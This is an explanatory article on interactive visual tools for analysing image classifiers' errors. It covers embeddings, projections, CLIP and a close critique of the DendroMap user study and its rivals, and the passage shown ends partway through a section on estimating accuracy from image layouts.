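# Interactive visual tools for analysing the errors of machine-learning models

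## The three tasks and the material a tool works with

An image classifier assigns each picture one class, such as "cat" or "truck", from a fixed list. Developers test it on pictures that people have labelled and that were kept out of its training. They usually summarise the results as accuracy, the share of pictures whose predicted class matches the label. Accuracy does not show whether the errors are spread evenly across the test set or concentrated in one kind of picture. It also does not distinguish wrong predictions from wrong labels, since either one produces a mismatch.

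Error analysis is the study of which examples a model gets wrong, and why. Much of the work is looking at examples, and a test set can hold tens of thousands, so people need help deciding where to look. The field of visual analytics builds interactive displays for such purposes. *VILOD* (2025), a paper on a labelling tool for object detection, repeats the field's standard definition as "the science of analytical reasoning facilitated by interactive visual interfaces". The computer sorts, counts and draws, and a person judges what the result means. *A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 259 papers, most of them from the preceding ten years. It listed 31 under improving the quality of data and labels and 19 under diagnosing models.

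### Three tasks and one example

Three tasks recur in this work. The first is to find subgroups on which accuracy is unusually high or low. A subgroup, which many papers call a slice, is a set of examples that share a property, such as photos taken at night. The second task is to estimate how the data is distributed over an attribute, a named property by which a user can filter and count examples, such as the colour of a car. The third is to find label errors among the misclassified images. An image is misclassified when the prediction differs from the label, whichever of the two is wrong. A label error is a recorded class that is wrong for the image. In *DendroMap*, a paper on browsing images in nested groups, Bertucci et al. (2022) gave all three tasks to the participants in a user study.

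The tasks depend on each other. In an invented example, a classifier runs on 1,000 photos, 800 taken by day and 200 at night. Someone checks the night errors and finds that in 20 of them the label was wrong and the model was right.

| | Photos | Errors as recorded | Accuracy as recorded | Errors after correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 800 | 40 | 95% | 40 | 95% |
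| Night | 200 | 60 | 70% | 40 | 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 90% | 80 | 92% |

The overall accuracy of 90% doesn't reveal the weakness at night. To find it, a user has to think of splitting the photos by time of day, or come across a display that happens to split them that way. The user then needs the number of night photos to judge the size of the problem. A user who saw the 60 night errors but guessed that the set held 400 night photos would put night accuracy at 85% and might move on. The user also needs this count to predict accuracy in actual use. If half the photos there are taken at night, the recorded day and night rates imply an overall accuracy of 82.5%.

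Correcting the wrong labels raises the measured night accuracy to 80%, narrows the gap to daytime from 25 points to 15, and lowers the night photos' share of the errors from 60% to 50%. A developer who collected more night photos to fix all 60 apparent errors would be trying to fix 20 that the model never made. Knowing that the errors cluster at night can also help the developer look for wrong labels, because a dark photo may be hard for the human labeller too.

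The corrected accuracy is 80% only because the model was right on those 20 photos. If a fox is labelled "dog" and the model predicts "cat", correcting the label does not change the accuracy. Some of the 140 night photos counted as correct may also have wrong labels that happen to match the model's wrong predictions. Correcting those labels would lower the accuracy, but a search limited to misclassified images would miss them.

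People still confine the search to misclassified photos because there are fewer to check, 100 instead of 1,000 in this example. Some tools build in this shortcut. Yuan and colleagues describe one whose designers assumed that instances misclassified by a trained classifier were likely to be mislabelled. The example was constructed so that this is true of a third of the night errors. For a real dataset, someone has to look at the photos and count how many are mislabelled.

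### Labels, predictions and the confusion matrix

For each test image, a tool normally has the recorded label, the model's prediction and its confidence. A classifier computes a probability for each class and predicts the class with the highest one; confidence is that probability. Confidence gives a rough way to sort errors. A wrong prediction at 0.99 is worth checking for a bad label, while one at 0.40, with the true class almost as probable, more likely means the image is hard to classify. Confidence can be badly off, so this sorting is only a first step.

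A confusion matrix is a grid that compares labels with predictions, often with a row for each labelled class and a column for each predicted class. Each cell holds the number of images with that combination. Correct predictions lie on the diagonal, and the cell in row "cat" and column "frog" counts the cats that the model took for frogs. A person can read the 100 cells of a ten-class matrix at a glance, but a thousand classes give a million cells. *Neo* (2021), from Apple, makes the matrix interactive. It supports labels that form a hierarchy, letting users open and close groups of classes, and models that predict several things about each example at once.

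A confusion matrix of any size splits the data only by class. In the invented example, time of day is not a class, so the night errors would be spread across many cells and the matrix would not show what they have in common.

Tabular data is easy to divide into subgroups. A census table has columns for age and marital status, so a user can filter on "over 60" and immediately see the subgroup's size and error rate. Images are harder to divide because an image is a grid of pixel values, none of which stands for "night" or "yellow car". A photo file may include a timestamp, but images in standard research datasets often come with only a class label. Bertucci et al. point out that this leaves users largely unable to filter, group or sort them. The tool therefore has to derive structure from the images themselves.

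### Embeddings, clusters and maps

Most tools get their measure of similarity from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred or a thousand, that a model computes for an example so that similar examples get similar lists. A common source is one of the last layers of the classifier under study. Which examples count as similar depends on the model and the layer. A network trained to tell cars from trucks, for example, may not separate day photos from night photos. For one of their datasets, Bertucci et al. chose a layer further from the output because they wanted properties less tied to the classes.

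Clustering sorts embeddings into groups. The k-means algorithm divides the images into a number of groups that the user chooses beforehand. Agglomerative clustering starts with each image as its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until one remains. This produces a tree that a user can cut at any level. Both methods produce unnamed groups, so a person has to look at the images in each one and decide what they have in common, if anything. Researchers use "coherence" to mean the degree to which a group's members fit one description.

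A projection turns the embeddings into a two-dimensional map with one point per image. Principal component analysis (PCA), the oldest of the usual methods, keeps the directions in which the data varies most. t-SNE and UMAP, the dominant methods for image embeddings, mainly try to keep neighbouring points close together. t-SNE converts the distances between embeddings into probabilities that two points are neighbours, then moves the points on the map until the probabilities there match the original ones as closely as possible. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours in a weighted network, then lays the network out in two dimensions. *InfoCIR* (2026), a system for analysing image search, uses UMAP partly because it can place new items on an existing map, whereas standard t-SNE usually has to recompute the whole map.

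A two-dimensional map cannot preserve all the distances among points with a thousand coordinates, which matters when users look for subgroups. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) cites evidence that t-SNE and UMAP are better than PCA for finding clusters, but warns against reading the distance between two clusters on such a map as their distance in the original data. Earlier theoretical work showed that t-SNE preserves round, well-separated clusters where the data has them. However, *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) shows that for any clearly clustered t-SNE map, data with arbitrarily weakly separated clusters can produce exactly the same map.

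Running the method again is an imperfect check. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that clusters and outliers change from run to run on some datasets, while on others the map is extremely stable but fits noise. Switching methods doesn't help much either. In *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026), t-SNE generally kept true neighbours together and false ones apart better than UMAP, but both were sensitive to small changes in the data. A clump of errors on a map is therefore a reason to open the images, but does not yet establish that the errors form a subgroup.

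### Images and text in one space

Users have to supply the words themselves when an embedding space holds only images, whereas a joint space holds both images and text. OpenAI's CLIP made joint spaces popular. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*.

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, which produce lists of numbers of the same length. The similarity of an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Training uses batches of N image-text pairs. Each batch allows N × N combinations of an image and a text, of which N are genuine, and training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the genuine pairs and lower that of the other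 N² − N. In effect, the model picks the matching text for each image from the N texts in the batch, and the matching image for each text, and the training loss averages the losses for these two tasks. With the batch size of 32,768 that Radford and colleagues used, each batch has more than a billion wrong combinations.

CLIP can classify images without further training by embedding the class names and assigning each image the class whose embedding is nearest to the image's. With this method, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of the benchmark's 1.28 million training images.

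Search is the more interesting use for error analysis. A user types "a photo taken at night", and the tool ranks the whole test set by similarity to the phrase. The ranking can nearly replace the missing table column, but similarity is a matter of degree, so someone has to decide where in the ranking "night" ends. That cutoff affects how many photos count as night photos, and therefore their error rate.

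Newer models extend the principle. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) describes embedding models built on a general vision-language model, and Google's Gemini Embedding 2, released in March 2026, puts text, images, video, audio and documents in a single space. A large language model that accepts images can also rank pictures against a phrase directly. In *Can Frontier LLMs Match Natively Multimodal Embeddings?*, Dutta and Kanungo (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched photos to captions about as well as Gemini Embedding 2. They judged embeddings the better choice when a system must answer quickly, because it can compute them in advance. This applies to interactive tools, which need quick answers.

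### From one mark per example to linked views

Designers of these displays often start from a rule that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman set down in *The Eyes Have It* (1996): "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". He had rediscovered it in ten projects. The overview shows the entire collection, zooming enlarges the part of interest, filtering removes what is not of interest, and details appear when the user selects an item, typically by clicking. Shneiderman wanted the display to update within 100 milliseconds of a change to a filter. He also assumed that the items have attributes to filter on, which images lack.

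Several early tools for machine learning met the demand for both overview and details by drawing one small mark for every example. Together the marks form a chart of the model's performance, and users can inspect each one. *ModelTracker* (Amershi, Chickering and colleagues, 2015) puts the content of many separate statistics and graphs into one display of examples, to spare developers the disruptive switch between building a model and studying its errors. *Squares* (Ren, Amershi and colleagues) does something similar for classifiers with many classes. Users can estimate the common performance measures from the display and still reach the data behind them.

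Facets Dive, which Google released in 2017, lets the user choose which attributes set the position and colour of each mark, and the mark can be the image itself. In *Facets*, Wexler (2017) tried it on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes. With recorded labels as rows and predictions as columns, the display became a confusion matrix filled with pictures. One picture labelled as a cat, which the model had classified as a frog, turned out to be a frog, an error in the label that the count in that cell would not have revealed.

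The same release included a simpler display of summary charts, which Wexler used to find a different kind of label error. In a census dataset, the test labels ended in a full stop and the training labels did not, so a program comparing them would have scored the model incorrectly. Google has since archived the Facets code. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the last change to May 2023.

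One display rarely serves all three tasks, so most later tools put several side by side, such as a map, bar charts, a table and a grid of images. These displays are far more useful when they are linked, so that selecting examples in one highlights or filters the same examples in the others. Statisticians introduced this technique, called brushing, for scatterplots in the 1980s. In the day and night example, clicking the "night" bar of a chart would leave 200 points on the map, recompute the confusion matrix for those 200 and fill the grid with their pictures. Clicking a cell of the matrix with many errors would then show the photos in that cell, some of which might be mislabelled. The chart can have a "night" bar only if a person or a model has supplied that attribute.

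Donghao Ren, the first author of *Squares*, later worked at Apple on a current example, *Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025), which links a UMAP map to charts and a table. The paper demonstrates the tool on 196,630 wine reviews. When a user restricts the charts to American, French and Italian wines, the map highlights the 140,732 reviews that remain. The tool also finds and labels clusters automatically, but it does so from the density of points on the flat map, so any distortions from the projection affect the clusters too. On a laptop-class chip, it drew up to four million points at 60 frames a second. Ren and colleagues present evidence on the tool's features and speed but left a user study for later, so whether it helps analysts reach better conclusions is untested.

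## DendroMap: nested groups of similar images and a test with 20 users

DendroMap groups images by their full embeddings, then draws the groups as nested rectangles filled with thumbnails. Embedding Atlas instead finds clusters on the flat map, after the projection has moved the points around. Bertucci et al., a team at Oregon State University, presented DendroMap at the IEEE VIS conference in October 2022. They also had 20 students answer questions using DendroMap and a more familiar display, and scored the answers.

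When a tool puts thumbnails on a t-SNE map in place of dots, they cover one another in the dense regions while much of the screen stays empty. Moving the thumbnails onto a regular grid uses the whole screen, but with 10,000 images each one is tiny. Spreading the images over the grid also distorts the map, so the views before and after a zoom can contain quite different images. In a tree of groups, each group's membership is fixed, so zooming in on a group always shows images from that group.

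### Building the tree

DendroMap accepts any embeddings. For their tests, Bertucci et al. took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and added three layers, the last with one output per class. They then trained it for 20 passes over either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes of 600 images each. Test accuracy was 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and 76.3% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 embeddings come from the first added layer and have 1,024 values per image; the CIFAR-100 embeddings come from the second and have 512.

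Agglomerative clustering, which merges the two most similar groups over and over, needs a rule for "most similar". DendroMap uses Ward linkage. The rule measures the spread of a group as the sum of the squared distances from its members to its centre, and merges the pair of groups whose union adds least to the total spread. For groups of n₁ and n₂ images whose centres lie a distance d apart, the addition is

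n₁ × n₂ × d² / (n₁ + n₂).

Merging two single images at a distance of 2 adds 1 × 1 × 4 / 2 = 2. Merging two groups of 50 images whose centres are the same distance apart adds 50 × 50 × 4 / 100 = 100. Small groups therefore merge early, and large ones merge late unless their centres are very close. Bertucci et al. chose this rule because it produces more balanced trees than the alternatives.

With 10,000 images, the algorithm makes 9,999 merges. Each merge joins two groups, so the result is a binary tree, or dendrogram, with the whole dataset at the top and single images at the bottom. The algorithm builds such a tree from any set of embeddings, even one with no natural clusters.

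### From the tree to the screen

A treemap draws a tree as rectangles within rectangles, each with an area roughly in proportion to what it contains. DendroMap starts with the full screen and cuts it in two wherever the tree branches. Bertucci et al. explain the cut with a group of ten images that branches into six and four, in a space 100 pixels wide and 90 high:

1. The space is wider than it is high, so the two parts go side by side. In a tall space they would go one above the other.
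2. The left part holds 6 of the 10 images, so its share of the width is 0.6.
3. The cut then moves to the edge of a whole thumbnail, so that no picture loses a side. If thumbnails are 20 pixels wide, for instance, five fit across the space. The left part gets 0.6 × 5 = 3 columns, or 60 pixels, and the right part gets the other 40.
4. A margin of 10 pixels around each part leaves the parent rectangle visible behind them.

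The same procedure then applies to each of the two parts. Older treemaps that cut a rectangle into parallel strips produce thin slivers when a group has many children. A binary tree avoids this because each group has at most two children.

The rounding in the third step can distort small rectangles. With thumbnails 30 pixels wide, only three columns fit. The published formula then rounds 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 down to one column for the group of six, which leaves more room for the group of four. Area is therefore only a rough guide to how many images a group contains, but DendroMap prints the exact number at the top of each rectangle, along with the model's accuracy on those images if it has predictions.

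Drawing the entire tree would fill the screen with margins, so a slider sets how many groups to show (eight by default). A second slider sets the thumbnail size. The program opens the tree level by level until it reaches the chosen number of groups. This method is simple and allows smooth animation, but it ignores how mixed each group is, so a fairly uniform group near the top of the tree opens before a very mixed one further down.

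Inside a rectangle, the thumbnails follow the order of the leaves along the bottom of the tree, which puts similar images near each other. If a group holds 150 images and there is room for 30 thumbnails, DendroMap divides 150 by 30 and shows every fifth image. Every sizeable branch therefore appears in the sample, but a user's estimates of proportions from the thumbnails are subject to sampling error. The division rounds down, which matters for groups only slightly too big for their rectangle. With 59 images and room for 30, the interval is one, so by the published rule the display would show the first 30 images and none of the other 29.

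Clicking a rectangle enlarges it to fill the screen and divides it into subgroups. More of its images then fit, so the user sees a larger share of a group's images at each deeper level. Clicking the outermost rectangle moves the user back up.

### Finding errors with the sidebar

One switch in the sidebar outlines misclassified images in red, and another fades the rest. Clicking a thumbnail shows a larger version with the image's label, its predicted class and the images closest to it in the embedding space.

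A class table gives figures for the group the user has opened, and pointing at a figure highlights the corresponding images in the treemap. In the sample that Bertucci et al. print, the row for "boy" has 91 images with that label, 105 with that prediction, an accuracy of 58%, a false negative rate of 42% and a false positive rate of 50%. About 53 of the 91 boys were classified correctly, so about 52 of the 105 "boy" predictions were wrong, which matches the 50% in the table. The column therefore gives the share of a class's predictions that are wrong. Statisticians normally use "false positive rate" for the share of images from other classes that receive the prediction, which here would be at most 16%.

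Bertucci et al. use three invented users to show how DendroMap's parts work together. One, Dave, examines the CIFAR-100 classifier. The default view has eight groups, and the one with the lowest accuracy consists mostly of human faces. The model's accuracy is 57% on this group (58.09% in the accompanying figure) and 76.3% over all classes. Dave opens the group and finds a subgroup where most predictions are "woman" or "girl" and most of those are wrong. In another subgroup, most predictions are "man" or "boy", and a similar share are wrong. He concludes that the model distinguishes male from female faces but has trouble distinguishing children from adults, and decides to collect more training images of women, girls, men and boys.

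The first half of this story supports the method, because Dave did not have to think of faces beforehand, and a list of 100 class accuracies would have scattered them over several rows. His explanation is harder to check with the tool. The class table counts the wrong "boy" predictions without breaking them down by label, so it can't separate men taken for boys from girls taken for boys. In the printed sample, the model predicted "boy" or "man" 203 times, but only 177 images carry either label, so at least 26 of those predictions were for images with other labels. Dave's explanation would still hold if those images were of babies, but not if they were of girls and women. A confusion matrix for the group would show which labels they had, but DendroMap doesn't include one, so Dave has to click through individual pictures.

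Another invented user, Anna, looks at a model's errors on the ImageNet classes for man-made objects. At first the red borders seem randomly scattered. When she raises the number of groups to 18, several stand out with accuracy above 90%, and most of these cover a single class, such as "racket". She then opens the least accurate group, then the least accurate group within it, and so on. The pictures become more cluttered as accuracy falls. One, labelled "sunglasses", shows two people on a park bench, one of them wearing sunglasses. The model predicted "park bench". Both objects are present, so it would be too simple to blame either the label or the model. Anna therefore considers switching to object detection, which can locate several objects in one image.

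The falling accuracy in this story is not evidence of a pattern in the errors. Anyone who keeps choosing the less accurate of two branches will arrive at a single misclassified image, with an accuracy of 0%, even if the errors are spread at random. The increasing clutter could be a real finding, but Anna judges it by eye along a path she chose for its errors. To test it, she would have to compare the model's accuracy on cluttered and uncluttered pictures across the whole set.

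The last scenario needs no model predictions. Priya, a data scientist in Southeast Asia, wants to know whether ImageNet suits her region. She finds that most of its taxis are black or yellow, while many in her country are multicoloured, and that the people in the pictures tend to have light skin. She makes a note to add images of multicoloured taxis and of people with darker skin, and to test her models on those subgroups separately.

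### The rival display and the study

For the comparison, Bertucci et al. built a t-SNE grid, which starts from an ordinary t-SNE map overlaid with evenly spaced grid points. An algorithm assigns an image to each grid point, keeping the total distance between images and grid points as small as possible. When a user clicks somewhere, the program arranges the images nearest to the click in a new grid, using 25 images for a five-by-five grid. Users can zoom in only one level.

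Grids of this kind were already popular with machine-learning practitioners. They can place dissimilar pictures side by side, so Karpathy, in *t-SNE visualization of CNN codes*, had drawn a bright red edge between neighbours whose full embeddings, of 4,096 numbers each, were far apart. Bertucci et al. describe no such marking in their version.

The researchers recruited 20 students through their department's mailing lists, 14 graduate students and six undergraduates, all of whom had taken at least one course in AI or machine learning. Each came in person, used both displays on a 32-inch monitor and received a $20 gift card. To keep participants from seeing the same images twice, the researchers made two sets of 40 CIFAR-100 classes, one of man-made objects such as chairs and bottles and one of living things such as tigers and trout, and each participant used a different set with each display.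 They used four combinations of display order and image set to balance out any advantage from going first or from easier pictures.

Participants had a short tutorial on each display and then did seven tasks while thinking aloud. Several tasks used images from a single class, such as ships for one display and dogs for the other.

| Task | Measure | t-SNE grid | DendroMap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sort 40 classes into four groups | Share of classes covered | 0.73 | 0.82 |
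| | Overlap between groups | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 2. Sort the images of one class into groups | Share of images covered | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| | Overlap between groups | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 3. Find two large groups with high accuracy | Accuracy of the chosen groups | 92.2% | 93.2% |
| 4. Estimate the proportions of four groups | Median KL divergence (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 5. Find an image from a description in words | Participants who succeeded | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
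| 6. Find an image from a picture of it | Participants who succeeded | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 7. Find a label error among misclassified images | Picks judged reasonable | 12 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

Average completion times did not differ significantly on any task. On the first task, DendroMap users covered more classes (p = 0.089) and grid users kept their groups more distinct (p = 0.062). Both p-values come from one-sided tests and are above the usual threshold of 0.05.

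To make the comparison fairer, the researchers added DendroMap's sidebar to the grid. They then removed the class table, the class filter and the similar-images panel from both displays, so that participants would rely on the main view. As a result, the study did not test the parts of DendroMap that Dave depends on most. The displays also still differed in a way that has little to do with layout, because DendroMap prints a count and an accuracy on every rectangle, while the grid has no groups to label. Participants found these figures useful, especially for the third and fourth tasks, and the study can't separate their effect from that of the nested rectangles.

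### Finding accurate subgroups

The third task comes closest to subgroup analysis. Participants looked for two large groups of ships or dogs that the model classified very accurately and that shared specific properties. The groups they picked with DendroMap had an average accuracy of 93.2%, compared with 92.2% with the grid. Neither accuracy nor group size differed significantly between the two tools.

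The model's accuracy on the whole CIFAR-10 test set was 92.8%, about the same as on the groups that participants chose as especially accurate. The right comparison would be with its accuracy for ships and for dogs, which Bertucci et al. do not report. If the model does badly on dogs, for example, 93% could be a good result for a group of dogs. But there is no sign in the published numbers that either display led people to subgroups where the model does unusually well.

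The task may partly explain this. When a model is right more than nine times out of ten, almost any large group has high accuracy, so good choices are hard to tell from random ones. Error analysis usually involves looking for groups with low accuracy. These are often small and easy to overlook, so a better display could help more. The study had no such task, so the kind of discovery in Dave's story remains untested with real users.

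Bertucci et al. noticed that participants mentioned the dogs' eyes, hair length and facial structure when describing their groups with DendroMap, but mostly kept to size, colour and background with the grid. The researchers report this as an observation, without counts. More specific descriptions would help a developer who wants to collect more images of a certain kind, provided that they are true of the group. The accuracy scores don't show whether the participants' descriptions were.

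### Estimating proportions

In the fourth task, participants estimated what percentage of cars were yellow, red, white or silver, or some other colour, or how many birds appeared against each of several backgrounds. The researchers counted the real proportions and scored each answer by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far an estimated distribution is from the true one. If p is the true share of a group and q the estimate, then

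KL divergence = the sum of p × ln(p / q) over all groups.

The result is 0 when every estimate is right and positive otherwise. In this invented example, a participant is 11 percentage points off on every colour:

| Colour | True share p | Estimate q | p × ln(p / q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.10 | 0.21 | −0.074 |
| Red | 0.20 | 0.31 | −0.088 |
| White or silver | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.129 |
| Other | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.137 |
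| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.104 |

That is close to the median of 0.10 for DendroMap. Someone who was 14 points off on every colour, in the same directions, would score 0.17, the median for the grid. If the real errors looked like these, DendroMap's advantage would be about three percentage points per group. The typical participant would still be off by more than ten points with either display, enough to estimate that a colour makes up a fifth of the cars when it makes up a tenth.

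The divergence penalises underestimating a group more heavily as the estimate approaches zero, and an answer of 0% for a colour that does occur makes the score infinite. A few extreme answers could therefore distort an average, so the median is the safer summary. Bertucci et al. also report that ten participants scored between 0 and 0.1 with DendroMap, compared with seven with the grid. They give no significance test for this task.

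Some of the benefit may come from the image counts that DendroMap prints. A user who finds a rectangle of mostly red cars can read how many images it holds, while a user of the grid has to estimate the proportion by eye.

### Picking out wrong labels

For the last task, each participant searched the misclassified images of one class for a picture with a wrong label. Bertucci et al. rated each pick as reasonable, somewhat reasonable or not reasonable. With DendroMap, 15 of the 20 picks were reasonable and three were somewhat reasonable. With the grid, 12 were reasonable and three were somewhat reasonable. They conclude that DendroMap is "likely more helpful" for this task, and suggest that clear boundaries between groups make it easier to go through many images systematically.

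The DendroMap paper reports no significance test, but the totals show that the difference could not have been statistically significant. Each person made one pick with each display, and three more people succeeded with DendroMap than with the grid. In the case most favourable to DendroMap, three people succeeded only with DendroMap and nobody succeeded only with the grid. If the displays were equally good, all three would have succeeded with DendroMap rather than the grid by chance one time in eight. Any other pattern with the same totals, such as four people against one, is weaker evidence.

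The scoring is also open to doubt because the people who judged the picks had designed the tool, and they do not mention hiding which display a pick came from. A "reasonable" pick is a looser standard than a confirmed label error, and confirmed errors are rare in this kind of data. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found 54 among the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Some of the successful picks may therefore have been blurry or ambiguous images with correct labels. Users were also asked for only one image, so the test does not show how many of the wrong labels in a class they would find, or how many correct labels they would flag.

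### What the participants preferred

The questionnaires gave the clearest results. Participants rated each display from 1 to 7 on ten statements. DendroMap scored higher on eight, the two displays tied on ease of use at 6.00, and the grid was slightly ahead on ease of learning, 6.45 to 6.30. Two differences were significant at the 95% level. DendroMap scored 6.05 to the grid's 5.15 on helping with detailed analysis, and 6.65 to 5.80 on whether participants would like to use the display again. Four more differences, including those for getting an overview and discovering new insights, were significant only at the 90% level.

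One participant said of the grid that "the boundaries between groups were not clearly defined", and another liked being able to narrow down a search with DendroMap without getting lost. These are believable reasons to prefer DendroMap. However, the statistical tests were one-sided, and with ten of them, one or two results could be significant by chance. Students recruited through the department's mailing lists may also have guessed which display the researchers had invented.

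Participants' ratings did not closely match their performance. They rated DendroMap more helpful for finding specific images (5.75 versus 5.10), but all 20 found the right images with both displays and took about the same time with each. For detailed analysis, they rated DendroMap almost a point higher, but the groups they selected with it were only one percentage point more accurate. Participants may have noticed benefits that the tasks did not measure, such as less effort. They may also have felt better informed simply because the images were arranged in neat boxes.

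Bertucci et al. acknowledge that any hierarchical display might have done as well as DendroMap against a flat grid. A grid with visible groups would also have been a stronger baseline. *Cluster-Aware Grid Layout* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to make one. The program first places the images so that neighbours are similar and each cluster stays compact, then swaps images along the borders until the clusters have simple convex outlines. In one example, an ordinary grid had put some handwritten eights far from the other eights and next to the threes, which could lead a user to think that the model confuses the two digits. The new layout puts the eights together. Zhou and colleagues also object that treemap methods ignore similarity within a cluster. This is only partly true of DendroMap, because similar images sit near each other along a row, though vertically adjacent images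 may come from distant branches. Zhou and colleagues had 54 people judge which cluster shapes look convex, but did not test whether the layout helps anyone find errors.

### Fidelity and cost

Bertucci et al. also tested, without users, how well each display preserves similarity. For each image, they counted how many of its nearest neighbours in the original embedding space were also among its nearest neighbours in the display. On the t-SNE map and the grid, they measured nearness by distance on the screen. In DendroMap, they counted the steps up the tree from one image to the smallest group that contains both images. They ran the test on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 and on each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes separately.

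The plain t-SNE map preserved the most neighbours in all 12 cases, as expected, since t-SNE is designed to preserve them. DendroMap came second and the grid last every time. Turning a map into a grid therefore loses some accuracy, and the tree loses less. However, the measure slightly overstates how well DendroMap does, because it uses every level of the tree. A user with eight rectangles on the screen sees only the top few levels and would have to zoom in many times to benefit from the rest.

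Clustering the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 took 36.8 seconds on a six-core computer, compared with 32.0 seconds for t-SNE. The program needs to do this only once per dataset, so it doesn't slow down the interaction. Larger datasets are a problem because clustering time grows at least with the square of the number of images, much faster than the time for approximate versions of t-SNE. ImageNet's training set, which is 128 times as large as the CIFAR-10 test set, would take about a week to cluster on the same computer.

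Users also cannot correct the finished tree by moving images or merging branches, which Bertucci et al. leave to future work. They may disagree with many of its groups, because a strict tree gives each image only one place. A photo of a red car at night can sit with the red cars or with the night photos, but not both. In *Exploratory Unstructured Data Analysis* (2026), 20 people explored a set of images and arranged their own concepts into maps, 16 of which were too fragmented and too shallow to form a strict hierarchy. However, 12 of the 20 went through all the images, in ten minutes on average, before spending more than half an hour on the map, and a tool that opens with an overview suits that way of working.

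### A honeycomb instead of a tree

*Semantic Hierarchical Exploration of Large Image Datasets* (Bäuerle, van Onzenoodt and colleagues, 2023) presents a rival design from Ulm University and its partners, the Hierarchical Image Explorer, which arranges images on a map without clustering them. UMAP places the images on a plane, which the program divides into equal hexagonal cells. A cell with several images shows only the one closest to its centre. As the user zooms in, the cells divide into smaller ones and more images appear, while a small map in the corner shows the user's position.

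This approach scales much better than a tree. The program can compute the layout from part of the data, then use UMAP to add the remaining images to the map. It works out in advance which cell each image belongs to at every zoom level, and loads only what is on the screen. Bäuerle and colleagues used the program to explore more than a million images.

They also argue that their design avoids the assumptions and settings that clustering requires. But the boundaries of the honeycomb's cells depend on where the grid falls, so an edge can cut through a group of similar pictures. Distortions in the map also carry over, as in Embedding Atlas. Cells are all the same size, whether they hold two images or 2,000, and the user has to select one to see its count. Each cell shows a single picture, which gives little idea of how varied the rest are, whereas a rectangle in DendroMap shows as many as will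 fit.

The honeycomb tool is stronger when images come with extra data, because users can filter by any recorded property and compare two selected groups in charts. In one of three invented scenarios, an engineer called Mary filters ImageNet to show only misclassified images. She sees no pattern in the overview, so she zooms in on an area of cars. There she finds that convertibles and sports cars get mixed up, and that close-ups of the front of a car appear under "grille" in one place and under a type of car in another. She asks for clearer labelling rules. Mary finds the pattern only because she decides to look at cars, whereas DendroMap would have given her a reason to start there by showing the accuracy for each group. Bäuerle and colleagues ran no user study, so they have no measurements to compare with DendroMap's.

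## Estimating proportions and accuracy from image layouts

A user looking over a display of images can form an impression of proportions, such as that a fifth of the cars are red or a quarter of the predictions are wrong. Participants in the DendroMap study estimated the first kind of proportion. In *Does the Layout Really Matter?* (Grossmann, Bernard and colleagues, 2021), 72 people estimated the second kind, a classifier's accuracy, from nine different layouts.

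The experiment imitates a common situation in which someone has labelled a few images, trained a model on them, and has to decide whether to label more. Most of the images are still unlabelled, so the program cannot compute the model's accuracy on them, but the person can look at the predictions and estimate how many are right.

### Nine layouts of the same 400 images

Each task showed 400 images from four classes. A coloured border around each image gave the predicted class, and participants set a slider to the percentage of predictions they thought were correct. They could zoom and pan. A one-minute timer discouraged them from counting, although the program did not enforce the limit.

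The researchers arranged the images with UMAP and varied two inputs, the image features and the predicted classes. They used either the full features or only lower-ranked PCA components that held 75% or 50% of the variance, which made the layout reflect image similarity less and loosened the natural groups. They also gave UMAP none, some or all of the predictions, which it used to pull each predicted class into its own cluster. Combining the three levels of each input gave nine layouts, from an almost random scatter to tight clusters of a single border colour.

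These layouts should expose errors in different ways. If images are placed by similarity alone, a sandal misclassified as a bag appears among other sandals, and its border colour differs from theirs. If they are placed by predicted class, the sandal appears among bags with the same border colour, so the viewer has to spot the error from the picture itself.

Each participant used the same layout for six tasks, which combined two image sets with three accuracy levels. The image sets were Fashion-MNIST, which contains small, simple pictures of clothing, and Animals with Attributes, which contains photos of animals in many poses. The classifier gave each image the class of its nearest labelled neighbours. The researchers chose 20 images to label so that accuracy was near 50%, 75% or 100%.

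Grossmann and colleagues recruited experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid them $3 each. They turned away anyone who failed a colour-vision test or gave an estimate below 80% for a display of digits that were all correctly labelled. After they removed two outliers, eight people remained for each layout. Only 31% of participants claimed above-average knowledge of machine learning.

### What people got right and wrong

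Participants clearly distinguished the three levels of accuracy (p < 0.001 for both image sets), but their estimates leaned towards the middle of the scale:

| Accuracy of the model | Average error, clothing | Average error, animals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | +3.9 points | +7.6 points |
| Medium | −9.8 points | −6.0 points |
| High | −10.9 points | −16.0 points |

Some of the underestimation in the bottom row is unavoidable, because nobody can overestimate by much when the true figure is close to 100%. One person's overestimate can also cancel another's underestimate in the averages, so a single user's error would typically be larger than the error in the table.

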